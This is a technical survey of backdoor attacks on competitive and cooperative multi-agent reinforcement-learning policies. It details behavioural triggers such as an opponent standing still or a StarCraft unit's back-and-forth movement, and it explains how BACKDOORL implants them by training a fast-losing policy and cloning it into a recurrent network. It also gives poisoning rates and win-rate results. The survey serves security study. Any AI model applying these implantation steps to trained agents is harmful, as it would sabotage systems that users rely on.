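# Backdoors in competitive and cooperative multi-agent policies

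## What a backdoor in a multi-agent policy is

A backdoor (or trojan) is hidden behaviour that somebody puts into a trained model on purpose. The model works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Security researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and in policies within two years. A policy is the function, here always a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, such as a steering command, a move in a game or an order to buy.

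When a policy shares its environment with other agents, the trigger can be something another agent does, such as an opponent standing still for a few time steps, so the attacker never has to alter the victim's input. In a team, one failing member can also worsen the performance of teammates that nobody tampered with. Papers in this field often mention self-driving cars and automated trading as the systems at risk, but nearly all of their experiments take place in simulated games.

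### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, such as a match, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

Value-based algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms change the policy directly, making actions more probable if they turned out better than average. The best-known is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. An agent that cannot see the whole state needs memory of what it saw earlier, so designers commonly give it a recurrent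 network, such as an LSTM or GRU, which carries information from step to step.

In both families of algorithms, only the reward defines the task. An attacker who can change the reward at chosen moments can therefore train the policy to do something else at those moments, and most backdoors rely on this.

### Two opponents, or a team

The standard model of a two-player contest is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states S, an action set for each player (A₁ and A₂), a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward function for each player (R₁ and R₂). Suppose the second player's policy π₂ never changes. From the first player's side, that opponent is now just part of the environment:

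T₁(s, a₁) = T(s, a₁, a₂), with a₂ drawn from π₂(· | s)

The same substitution works for the reward. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can try to solve. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) defend the assumption of a fixed opponent on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. The attacker does not need to know how the frozen policy works, only to play against it many times.

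The usual model of a team is the Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function over the team's joint action, a single reward function that all agents share, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and a discount factor or time limit. No agent sees the state itself. Each agent chooses its actions from its own history of actions and observations, so a teammate's behaviour can affect those choices only if it shows up in that history.

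In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy for such a problem grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas for a single agent that sees everything it grows only polynomially. Practitioners make the problem easier with centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's history and the true state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. The attacks on teams mostly target three algorithms that train this way.

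VDN (value decomposition networks) deals with the fact that a shared reward tells an agent little about its own contribution. According to *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), agents that learn directly from the team reward mostly see rewards that other agents' actions earned. VDN therefore gives each agent i its own function Qᵢ, which depends on that agent's history hᵢ and action aᵢ, and trains the sum to predict the team's return:

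Qₜₒₜ(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

A sum is largest when each term is largest, so after training every agent can simply take its own best action.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, keeps that guarantee but replaces the sum with a small "mixing" network whose weights depend on the global state. The only condition is that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

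∂Qₜₒₜ / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX uses non-negative weights in its mixing network to ensure that the team value never decreases when an individual agent's value increases. It can represent many more team values than VDN, but it cannot exactly represent those in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step.

MAPPO adapts PPO to teams of agents. Each agent's policy sees only local observations, while the value function, a second network that estimates how promising the situation is, receives global information and is used only during training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found that MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on most of their StarCraft maps. On one map where six units face eight, MAPPO won 88% of games and QMIX won 9%. They also let agents of the same type share a single network,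 which is common practice, but it means that tampering with the network affects every agent that uses it.

Four groups of games supply most of the experiments:

- Simulated robot contests, in which humanoid bodies with 17 joints or four-legged "ants" with 8 race to a line, block a runner or wrestle on a round platform.
- Two-player Atari games, namely Pong, Boxing and Surround.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent commands one unit and the team must destroy all the enemy's units.
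- Pursuit, in which a team of pursuers tries to catch evaders on a grid.

### Normal play without the trigger, failure with it

A backdoored policy has to play as well as an honestly trained one when the trigger is absent, and it has to fail when the trigger appears. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2020, put this into symbols. Let R(π, E) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in an environment E. Let π be the clean policy, π′ the backdoored one, and E′ the same environment with the trigger in it. Then the attacker wants:

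1. |R(π, E) − R(π′, E)| < ε₁
2. R(π, E) − R(π′, E′) as large as possible
3. |R(π, E) − R(π, E′)| < ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. The third line is easy to skip, but the definition depends on it. It requires that the trigger leave a clean policy undisturbed. Without it, any situation that confuses every policy, tampered with or not, would count as a backdoor.

For competitive games, *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) calls the two requirements effectiveness and stealthiness, and stealthiness includes that the trigger should look unremarkable to a person watching the match. Experimenters measure the absence of side effects by clean performance, which is how well the backdoored policy does when no trigger appears. They measure the failure in more than one way. The trigger success rate is the share of shown triggers after which the victim carries out the implanted actions.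 The attack success rate, which papers on teams prefer, is the relative fall in the team's win rate. The first rate can be high while the second is low, since a policy may obey the trigger for four steps and still win.

The TrojDRL experiments are an early example of backdoor attacks on policies. The experimenters used a 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger and placed it in the upper left corner of the latest video frame in six Atari games. They added it to as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. In the stronger version of the attack, they forced the agent to take a target action in half of those states and some other action in the rest, and they replaced the reward with +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The trained policies chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, a backdoored policy lost a life after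 24 patched states on average, while a clean policy lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 states and the clean one 613, but both figures vary so much between runs that the difference means little.

Such a patch works only if the attacker can write into the victim's input at the moment of the attack. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) object in *Fox in the Henhouse* that an attacker with that much access would hardly need a backdoor. This is slightly overstated, because writing briefly to a camera feed takes less access than controlling a whole system, but the general point holds for most systems in which agents interact. Gleave and colleagues give the plainest examples. Another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but only in physically possible ways, and cannot make a building vanish. A trader can send orders that appear in a rival's market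 data but cannot edit other traders' orders.

In these settings the trigger has to reach the victim through the shared environment. An agent that the attacker controls performs a sequence of actions that the rules allow, and this behavioural trigger reaches the victim as an ordinary observation. A patch added to the victim's input is certain to be in view, but a movement may go unseen. *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) starts from this problem, because a team member with partial observation often cannot see the teammate who performs the trigger.

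### Policies that lose without any tampering

Strange behaviour by an opponent can also beat a policy that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can train an opponent to do this. Researchers call the opponent's policy an adversarial policy, and its behaviour can be mistaken for a behavioural trigger.

Gleave and colleagues froze published policies for the simulated robot contests and trained an opponent against each, using the reduction to a single-agent problem. The training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had trained for. In You Shall Not Pass, where one humanoid tries to run past another, the trained opponent never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted heap and wins 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

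The fallen opponent beats the runner through what the runner observes, not by blocking its way. The experimenters repeated the games with a "masked" runner, whose observation of the opponent they had replaced with a fixed starting position. This runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial opponent, although it did worse than the ordinary runner against a normal one, as expected of a player that cannot see its opponent. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the victims' losses either, at least not in every game. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won fewer than 1% of the games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout, where the victims seem to have been fragile in general.

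Wu, Guo and colleagues presented a more efficient search in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (USENIX Security, 2021). They built an approximate copy of the victim's policy, used it to estimate when the opponent's position most affects the victim's decisions, and rewarded their opponent for changing the victim's actions at those moments. Their opponents won an average of 60% of the robot games, compared with 50% for the earlier method, and 100% of simulated Pong games, compared with 90%.

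An attacker plants a backdoor by interfering with the victim's training and choosing the trigger in advance, so they don't need to search for a weakness afterwards. Liu and colleagues stress that any opponent who knows the trigger can use it. An adversarial policy, by contrast, is found by searching against one particular victim, and may be less effective against others.

However, the two can look the same in the record of a single lost match, where an opponent did something odd and a competent policy collapsed. In principle, the third condition in the definition separates them, because one can repeat the odd behaviour against a cleanly trained policy and see whether that policy also collapses. But a user who downloaded the policy, or paid somebody else to train it, usually has no cleanly trained version to compare it with.

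### Who the attacker may be

Training is expensive, so developers rely on others, who gain different kinds of control over the policy. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is a developer who trains the victim's policy or publishes one for download. The user would notice a suspicious extra branch in the program's code but cannot find a backdoor by reading a neural network's parameters. Chen and colleagues assume a contractor on a cloud platform who manipulates team rewards and actions during training and later uses one agent in the team to perform the trigger. TrojDRL includes a weaker attacker, who supplies only a doctored training environment and so controls states and rewards but not the agent's actions.

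The supplier that Liu and colleagues describe can do even less. The user downloads a ready-made opponent to practise against, and that opponent can only play. The attacker in *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) can do much more. This attacker takes part in the system as one of its users, retrains a clean team model and returns it to the team as a hidden "traitor", which an enemy unit later triggers.

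| Attacker's position | Control during training | Control once the victim is in use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer, or publisher of a finished policy | From some of the rewards and actions up to the whole policy | The moves of an opponent or of one teammate | Wang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Supplier of an opponent to train against | The opponent's moves and nothing else | The moves of any opponent that knows the trigger | Liu and colleagues |
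| Member of the team | Retraining of one agent that then joins clean teammates | The moves of an enemy unit | Fang and colleagues |

The attacker's position also determines what the user could have noticed. A user who outsources training receives a finished network and can examine little besides its behaviour. If the user instead trains against a borrowed opponent, they have the code, the rewards and the complete record of the games, but every move in that record is legal.

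## How another agent's behaviour works as a trigger

An attacker who can edit the victim's input decides exactly what the victim receives. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defending trained policies, gives the edited observation as

s′ = m ⊙ s + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ

A trigger pattern can be written directly into the victim's observation, replacing some entries and leaving the rest unchanged. With a behavioural trigger, the attacker's agent makes a move, and the rules of the game combine that move with the victim's own action and the rest of the situation to produce the next observation. The same move can therefore look different to the victim each time.

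### The path from action to response

Let aₜ be the attacker's action at time step t and bₜ the victim's. If the victim has a recurrent network with memory h, one pass along the path looks like this:

1. The state changes: sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)
2. The victim observes part of the new state: oₜ₊₁ = O(sₜ₊₁)
3. The memory takes in the observation: hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ₊₁)
4. The victim acts on its memory: bₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | hₜ₊₁)

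A trigger takes several passes, and the victim needs further passes to carry out the implanted behaviour. The signal can be lost at any of the four steps.

To work as a trigger, the other agent's action has to affect the state. Liu and colleagues tried all 27 three-move triggers in Pong, where a paddle can go up, go down or do nothing (a no-op), and published a selection. When the implanted response was three moves down, a trigger of three moves up had a success rate of 65.1%, while the mixed triggers "down, no-op, up" and "up, up, down" reached only 14.5% each. This is probably because repeated moves carry the paddle a long way, while a move down followed by a move up returns it to where it started. The exact figures are uncertain because the same pairing (three no-ops, then three moves down) has a success rate of 67.3% in one of the paper's tables and 39.7% in another. Any ranking among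 the repeated triggers is therefore unreliable, although all of them did better than the mixed ones.

The victim must also be able to observe the behaviour that serves as the trigger. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, an agent observes only what lies within a radius of 9 game units. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) lists the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and type of each unit within that radius as part of the observation. The agent also receives the last action of each visible teammate, but not of enemies, so it can recognise an enemy's move only from the change in the enemy's position. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an enemy's entries in the observation become zeros once it leaves the radius. They stay zeros whatever the enemy does there.

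The victim's memory then has to keep a trace of the trigger until the victim has done its damage. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM so that the opponent could show the trigger briefly and return to normal play. They note that an LSTM's memory lasts at most hundreds of steps and fades gradually, so they trained the victim to lose as fast as possible once triggered. Most of the 500 matches they sampled ended after 60 to 70 steps.

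A recurrent network helps but isn't necessary. Liu and colleagues gave all their victims the ten most recent video frames, enough to hold a four-step trigger and a four-step response. Victims with a plain convolutional network, which has no other memory, obeyed the trigger 31% to 67% of the time, depending on the game and training algorithm. Victims with an LSTM obeyed it 39% to 91% of the time and did better for every combination of game and algorithm. Since the trigger was still in the input when the victim had to respond, the LSTM's advantage probably doesn't come from remembering it. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the LSTM being better at learning long-range connections, since the victim has to connect its obedience with a reward that comes later.

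Finally, the trace has to change what the victim does, which is harder if the victim has little reason to attend to the other player. A Pong player can do well by watching the ball, while a Boxing player has to respond to the opponent. With an LSTM trained by PPO, the trigger success rate was 48.0% in Pong and 91.3% in Boxing. With a convolutional network, the rates were almost equal, at 34.4% and 35.0%, so close interaction between the players is not enough on its own to raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues also point out that their method of implanting the backdoor works better when players interact closely, so the gap between the games may be due as much to training as to perception.

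If ordinary opponents often make the trigger movement by chance, they will activate the backdoor and lower the victim's clean performance. In Surround, Liu and colleagues found that a backdoored victim playing a normal opponent produced the implanted actions 0.7% of the time when the response was four no-ops and 0.09% when it was eight.

### Why standing still became the usual trigger

The victim must recognise the trigger, but a person watching must not notice it. Wang and colleagues chose standing still as a compromise between these conflicting demands. It attracts less attention than an abnormal movement, but it differs enough from normal behaviour for the victim to recognise, since a normal opponent in a race or wrestling match keeps moving. Liu and colleagues give much the same reason for their default trigger of four consecutive no-ops.

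A backdoor's trigger must also leave a clean policy undisturbed, and standing still does. In Pong tests by Liu and colleagues, a cleanly trained player had an average return (total reward per game) of 18.9 against an opponent that never showed the trigger, and 19.4 against one that showed it for 30% of its time steps. Gleave and colleagues likewise found that motionless opponents almost never won in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass. An idle opponent is normally easy to beat, so a victim that loses badly to one is probably responding to a backdoor.

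The evidence that observers would miss the trigger is weaker. Wang and colleagues state that the human eye could not discern it in any of their experiments, but they describe no test with observers and concede that a long pause is easier to spot. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) instead calls such triggers stealthy because a defender has to recognise a subtle pattern spread over several steps. This reason is more convincing, since any single frame of a motionless opponent looks normal and a defender has to know which period of stillness is the trigger.

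The timing of the trigger also matters. In three of their four games, Wang and colleagues had the opponent stand still at the start. They delayed the trigger in Sumo because a match in which the wrestlers never touch is a tie, and a delay of about 60 time steps worked best. Liu and colleagues let the opponent show the trigger at any point and train a small network to choose when. Chen and colleagues train a trigger policy for the same purpose in teams.

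### Longer triggers and other movements

Wang and colleagues varied how long the opponent stood still and ran 1,000 matches for each duration. The table compares the victim's win rate at each duration with its win rate against an opponent that showed no trigger.

| Game | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
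| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

Longer triggers generally did more harm, but the effect varied by game. Five steps were enough to ruin the humanoid racer's performance but hardly affected the ant. The length of the race may explain the difference. A policy trained to lose quickly needed 223 steps on average to lose the ant race and only 54 to lose the humanoid one, so the ant's memory has to hold the signal about four times as long. A motionless ant may also be harder to tell from a moving one.

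A 100-step trigger hardly tests memory in the humanoid race or in You Shall Not Pass, where a policy trained to lose does so in 54 and 63 steps respectively. The opponent can stand still for the whole match, so the victim observes the trigger until the end.

The victim's win rate also doesn't show how much the attacker gains. In the humanoid race, between 85% and 95% of the triggered matches were ties, so the victim stopped winning but the attacker seldom won either. In Sumo, the victim's win rate barely changed as the trigger grew beyond ten steps. But its loss rate, which the table omits but can be calculated from the wins and ties, rose from about 3% with a five-step trigger to 37% with a 100-step trigger.

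Liu and colleagues did not find longer triggers reliably more effective. In Surround, they compared triggers of four and eight no-ops against an LSTM victim whose average return was about 9 without the trigger. When the opponent spent 30% of its time steps on the trigger, the victim's return fell to 0.7 with four no-ops but only to 6.5 with eight. They attribute this to the longer trigger taking more of the attacker's time, during which its agent may be making poor moves.

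The comparison also depends on how often the attacker can give the signal. If triggers fill 30% of the time steps in both cases, an attacker who uses eight no-ops gives the signal half as often as one who uses four, and so gets half as many chances at a response. Each trigger also causes only a short run of bad actions before the victim plays normally again. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one trigger is supposed to make the victim lose the whole match, so the attacker has to pause only once. The two results are compatible because a long trigger is worthwhile if one activation decides the game, but much less so if the attacker has to repeat it.

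Wang and colleagues also replaced standing still with a shift to the left and, for the humanoids, with a bent left arm, and both worked. The ant won 22.9% of its races after the shift, compared with 23.8% in the main experiment, where the opponent stood still. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim's win rate fell to 0.0% with the bent arm, 21.8% with the shift and 17.0% with standing still. Wang and colleagues do not state how long each movement lasted, so the comparison is rough, but the bent arm was clearly no harder for the victims to recognise.

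The victims in these contests receive the positions of the opponent's joints as numbers, so a bend that a spectator might overlook clearly changes a few of their inputs. Standing still was therefore not the only trigger the victim could learn, and perhaps not the easiest. The case for using standing still rests on how it looks to people, which nobody measured in these experiments.

### Triggers made of positions and moves

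The positions that other agents move into can also serve as a trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, an early example, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) backdoored a simulated controller for an autonomous car. The triggers were particular combinations of the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds, which a malicious human driver could bring about. When triggered, the controller caused a traffic jam or drove into the car in front. Without the trigger, its reward fell by at most 1%.

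*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an instant trigger, a combination of positions and speeds at one moment, from a sequential trigger, which spans several time steps. An instant trigger puts the whole signal into a single observation, where a detector looking for unusual inputs might find it. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) give this as their reason for spreading the trigger over time in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Fang and colleagues adopt the same definition for BLAST.

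The building block is a constraint on where the attacker's unit stands relative to the victim at one time step. It combines the two positions by an arithmetic operation, usually subtraction, and compares the result with a constant. For example, xᵉ − xᵇ < 9.0 means that the enemy unit e is less than 9 units east of the backdoored unit b. A spatiotemporal trigger over n consecutive time steps, ending at step t, is a pair (Ψ, ζ):

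- Ψ is a logic formula that joins such constraints, at any of the n steps, by "and", "or" or "if … then … else".
- ζ = (aₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, aₜ) is the sequence of actions that the attacker's unit performs.

ζ specifies the attacker's actions, while Ψ describes what will appear in the victim's observation. In StarCraft the victim does not receive the enemy's actions, so it can learn to recognise only Ψ. Performing ζ does not guarantee Ψ, because the relative position also changes when the victim moves.

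Fang and colleagues' Trigger-1, which they use on two StarCraft maps, lasts five time steps. The enemy unit starts almost due east of the victim, at most 0.1 units to the north or south, and stays on that line. It steps towards the victim, steps back, and does the same again:

| Time step | Enemy's distance east of the victim | Value in the victim's observation | Enemy's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − 4 | 8.8 to 9.0 | 0.98 to 1.00 | west, towards the victim |
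| t − 3 | 6.1 to 6.3 | 0.68 to 0.70 | east, away |
| t − 2 | 8.8 to 9.0 | 0.98 to 1.00 | west, towards the victim |
| t − 1 | 6.1 to 6.3 | 0.68 to 0.70 | east, away |
| t | 8.8 to 9.0 | 0.98 to 1.00 | trigger complete |

Yu, Yan and Liu report the distances, and Fang and colleagues report the smaller values. Both sets of numbers describe the same trigger, because the game software divides distances by 9 before passing them to the agents (*Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

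The two distance bands fit the game's rules, which let a unit see up to a distance of 9 and shoot up to a distance of 6. The enemy moves between the edge of the victim's sight and a point just outside its firing range, so the victim can see it at all five steps but cannot attack it at any of them. The outer band is so close to the limit of sight that if the victim steps west at the wrong moment, the enemy drops out of view and the pattern breaks.

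Each observation in the sequence is ordinary on its own, since enemies stand 9 or 6 units away in every battle. The enemy's position is the same at steps t − 4 and t, but the backdoor should activate only at step t, and a network without memory could not tell the two steps apart by that position. The StarCraft victims have a GRU, which must combine the five positions. It must then retain information about them, because Fang and colleagues train the misbehaviour to last for 20 time steps after the trigger on two of their maps and for 40 on a third.

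Skilled StarCraft players often move units in and out of range to draw an enemy into a chase, a technique called kiting, and a spectator might mistake the trigger's two short steps back and forth for that. In the experiments, however, the game's built-in script controls the enemy army and sends it to attack at the start of each battle, so someone who knows the script might well wonder about a unit that retreats twice.

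The definition also covers games played on a grid, where exact positions replace the narrow bands. In Pursuit, an evader starts two cells from the backdoored pursuer along each axis and walks once around a small square, moving west, south, east and then north.

Fang and colleagues' procedure for showing the trigger makes the attacker's task easier. In each poisoned episode, they look for any enemy unit that the victim can observe and that already satisfies the first constraint, control it for the length of the trigger, and then return it to the script. An attacker who commands one particular unit would first have to manoeuvre it onto the right line at the right distance during the battle.

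The standard StarCraft maps also make the trigger easier to observe. *SMACv2* (2022) notes that both armies start close together, so most of what a unit needs to know is already in view. It proposes a harder version in which only the first unit to sight an enemy can observe it for the rest of the battle. In that version, even if an enemy performed Trigger-1 perfectly and at the right distance, the backdoored unit would not observe it unless it had been the first to see that enemy.

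## Implanting a backdoor when the attacker trains the policy

A movement works as a trigger only after a policy has learned to respond to it, and an attacker can teach that response most directly by training the policy. Wang and colleagues did this in BACKDOORL (IJCAI 2021), which they describe as the first backdoor attack on competitive reinforcement learning. They regard the traffic triggers of *Stop-and-Go* as a limited form of editing the victim's input, because the backdoored controller did not interact with the other vehicles.

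The attacker is the developer who trains or publishes the policy, and can do anything during training. Once the user has the policy, the attacker can influence it only by playing against it, so the backdoor must be entirely contained in the finished network.

A single mistake rarely loses a match, so the backdoor has to keep the victim playing badly long after the opponent has given a brief trigger and returned to normal play. Wang and colleagues trained the losing behaviour as a separate policy, joined it to a good policy with a switch, and then trained a single network to imitate the combination.

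### Training a policy to lose quickly

The simplest losing behaviour is to stand still, but this can be slow. In the ant version of Run to Goal, a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path, and the opponent needs many steps to get around it. The ant would lose faster if it stepped aside before stopping. Designing such a routine by hand for every game takes time and expertise.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the routine instead. They froze the opponent's policy, which turns the match into a single-agent problem, and trained the other agent with PPO to maximise

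Σₜ γᵗ (c − R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)), with c < 0

Here R is the ordinary reward, which guides an agent towards winning, so the minus sign rewards failing. The constant c is a fixed penalty for each step of the match. The method adapts the search for adversarial policies, but trains the agent to lose to the frozen policy.

A simplified case shows why this favours a quick defeat. Suppose that losing at step T costs L points in the ordinary game and that nothing else earns or costs any points. The sum is then

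γᵀL − |c| (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the penalty grows, so an earlier loss scores higher. With the illustrative values γ = 0.99, L = 100 and c = −1, a loss at step 54 scores about 16 and a loss at step 110 scores about −34.

In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the policy trained to lose quickly failed after 53.56 steps on average, compared with 109.87 for a dummy that took no action. The differences were smaller in the other contests, with 40.23 steps against 60.87 in Sumo, 223.48 against 265.79 in the ant race, and 62.96 against 71.68 in You Shall Not Pass.

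Losing quickly matters because the victim's memory of the trigger fades. A victim that loses in 54 steps has to remember the trigger for about half as long as one that loses in 110.

In *PolicyCleanse*, a paper on detecting these backdoors, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) give evidence that the attack works better when the victim loses quickly. They built victims that lose more slowly to see whether these would escape their detector. The slower victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective in all four contests. In three of the four, the victims did little worse with the trigger than without it.

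This supports the argument about memory but doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Guo and colleagues made the losing policy slower by stopping its training early, which they point out also made it worse at losing. They tested only one agent per game.

Guo and colleagues also tried implanting two simpler behaviours, standing still and acting at random. Ant victims with these backdoors failed in at most 39.4% of matches and humanoid victims in at most 75.9%. The ants' failure rate is lower than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where a normal ant lost 46.0% of races against another normal ant. The two teams may have counted failures differently, but the ants' low failure rate fits the observation that a motionless ant gets in its opponent's way.

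### From a switch to a single network

With a losing policy π_fail and a winning policy π_win, the attacker can write down the desired victim directly:

π_hard(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger has appeared, and π_win(s) otherwise

This policy does exactly what the attacker wants, but it needs a true-or-false variable that records whether the trigger has appeared, and a branch in the program that checks it. A user who read the program would find both. Wang and colleagues therefore used the hard-coded victim only as a teacher. They generated its lessons as follows:

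1. The hard-coded victim plays against an opponent that normally follows a winning policy.
2. At each step, the opponent may begin the trigger with a set probability. It performs the trigger actions in order and then returns to its winning policy.
3. The victim's program reads the true-or-false variable from the opponent's program and switches to π_fail.
4. The experimenters record the states and the victim's actions, but leave the variable out of the record.

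The records contain a mixture of normal games and games in which the victim sees the trigger, switches and fails. A new network then learns from them by behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. It receives each recorded state and adjusts its weights so that its own action comes closer to the recorded one. Over games i and time steps t, it minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(π(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾), aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

where ℓ measures the distance between two actions, for example by the squared error. This stage uses no reward. The network was a two-layer LSTM, and it learned the backdoor reliably after about 150 passes through the data.

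Because the records lack the variable, the network has to recognise the trigger by its effect on the observations and then retain that information. Without memory it could not do this. Suppose that the opponent finished the trigger 20 steps ago. The current state may look the same as in a normal game, yet the recorded action is a losing one in the first case and a winning one in the second. Under squared error, the best that a network without memory can do is to output the average:

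π(s) = (1 − q(s)) π_win(s) + q(s) π_fail(s)

where q(s) is the share of recorded visits to state s that came after a trigger. An LSTM can base its estimate of q on the whole history of the game, so the estimate stays close to 0 or 1 as long as the memory is clear. As the memory fades, the estimate drifts back towards an average, and the victim's action becomes a blend of playing to win and playing to lose.

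The finished network contains no suspicious branch, but the user can see that it is recurrent. The published runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked in You Shall Not Pass had no memory, so a user might wonder why the delivered policy needs memory. That would be weak evidence of tampering, since recurrent networks are common.

### Win rates with and without the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four contests between simulated robots, with standing still as the trigger. They measured each win rate over 1,000 games and repeated the training three times to estimate how much the results vary. The table gives the share of matches the victim won, tied and lost, in that order. Its first column of results is a baseline measured on two normal agents.

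| Contest | Two normal agents | Backdoored victim, no trigger | Backdoored victim, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0% | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0% | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2% | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2% | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 / 0.0 / 50.5% | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1% | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1% | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7% | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4% |

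Wang and colleagues report a drop of 17% to 37% in the victim's win rate. These are percentage points, from 17.2 in Sumo to 37.2 in the humanoid race. Papers on teams calculate the attack success rate as the drop relative to the win rate without the trigger. By that measure, the drop is 52% in the ant race, 61% in Sumo, 66% in You Shall Not Pass and 79% in the humanoid race.

Without the trigger, the backdoored victim's win rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the baseline in three of the contests. That is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for a win rate near 50% measured over 1,000 games. In Sumo, its win rate was 7.4 points below the baseline, which is too large a gap to attribute to sampling. It lost about as often as the baseline and tied more. The claim that a backdoored victim performs comparably to a normal agent is therefore weaker for Sumo.

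Wang and colleagues also state that the victim's losing rate rises by 4% to 33%, and they argue that extra ties are bad for the victim because wins fall and losses rise. The losing rate did rise by that much in three contests, but in the humanoid race it fell from 52.2% to 20.8% while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%.

The trigger was counterproductive for an attacker who wants to win the race, since the opponent won 52.2% of races without it and 20.8% with it. If a tie counted as half a win, the victim's score would fall only from about 47% to about 45%. The backdoor is useful here only to an attacker who wants the victim to miss its goal and doesn't mind missing its own.

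The reward may explain the ties. Gleave and colleagues trained their opponents in this family of contests with a final reward that was negative for both losses and ties, and they note that the contests' designers had used a similar one. If Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of such a reward, the losing policy gained as much from a tie as from a defeat, and the penalty per step favoured whichever came sooner. You Shall Not Pass allows no ties, so every win the victim gave up there became a loss.

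### How much of the training data carries the trigger

In the ant race, Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and again played 1,000 games at each setting. With the trigger shown, the victim's results were:

| Poisoning rate | Victim wins | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.2% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 40.7% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 32.6% | 66.1% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 70.6% |

They conclude that a higher poisoning rate makes the attack more harmful and less stealthy. The table supports the claim about harm, but they did not publish the victim's win rate without the trigger at each poisoning rate, so the effect on stealth is unknown. A drop in that win rate is the main threat to this attacker's stealth, because the user never sees the training games. Some drop seems likely, because the more recorded games end in deliberate failure, the more the network will lean towards losing when it is unclear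 whether the trigger has appeared.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main experiment, the triggered victim won 23.8% of ant races, fewer than at the highest poisoning rate in the table. Wang and colleagues do not state the poisoning rate for the main experiment. Guo and colleagues, who followed the same configuration, report a default trigger of 25 steps, shown with a probability of 20%. That length is consistent with the main result, which lies between the results for triggers of 10 and 30 steps. If the 20% was also the poisoning rate, it fits the main result poorly, because the victim in the table won 40.7% of its races at that rate. The main experiment and the one in the table probably differed in some other setting as well.

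### Other teams' attempts to rebuild the attack

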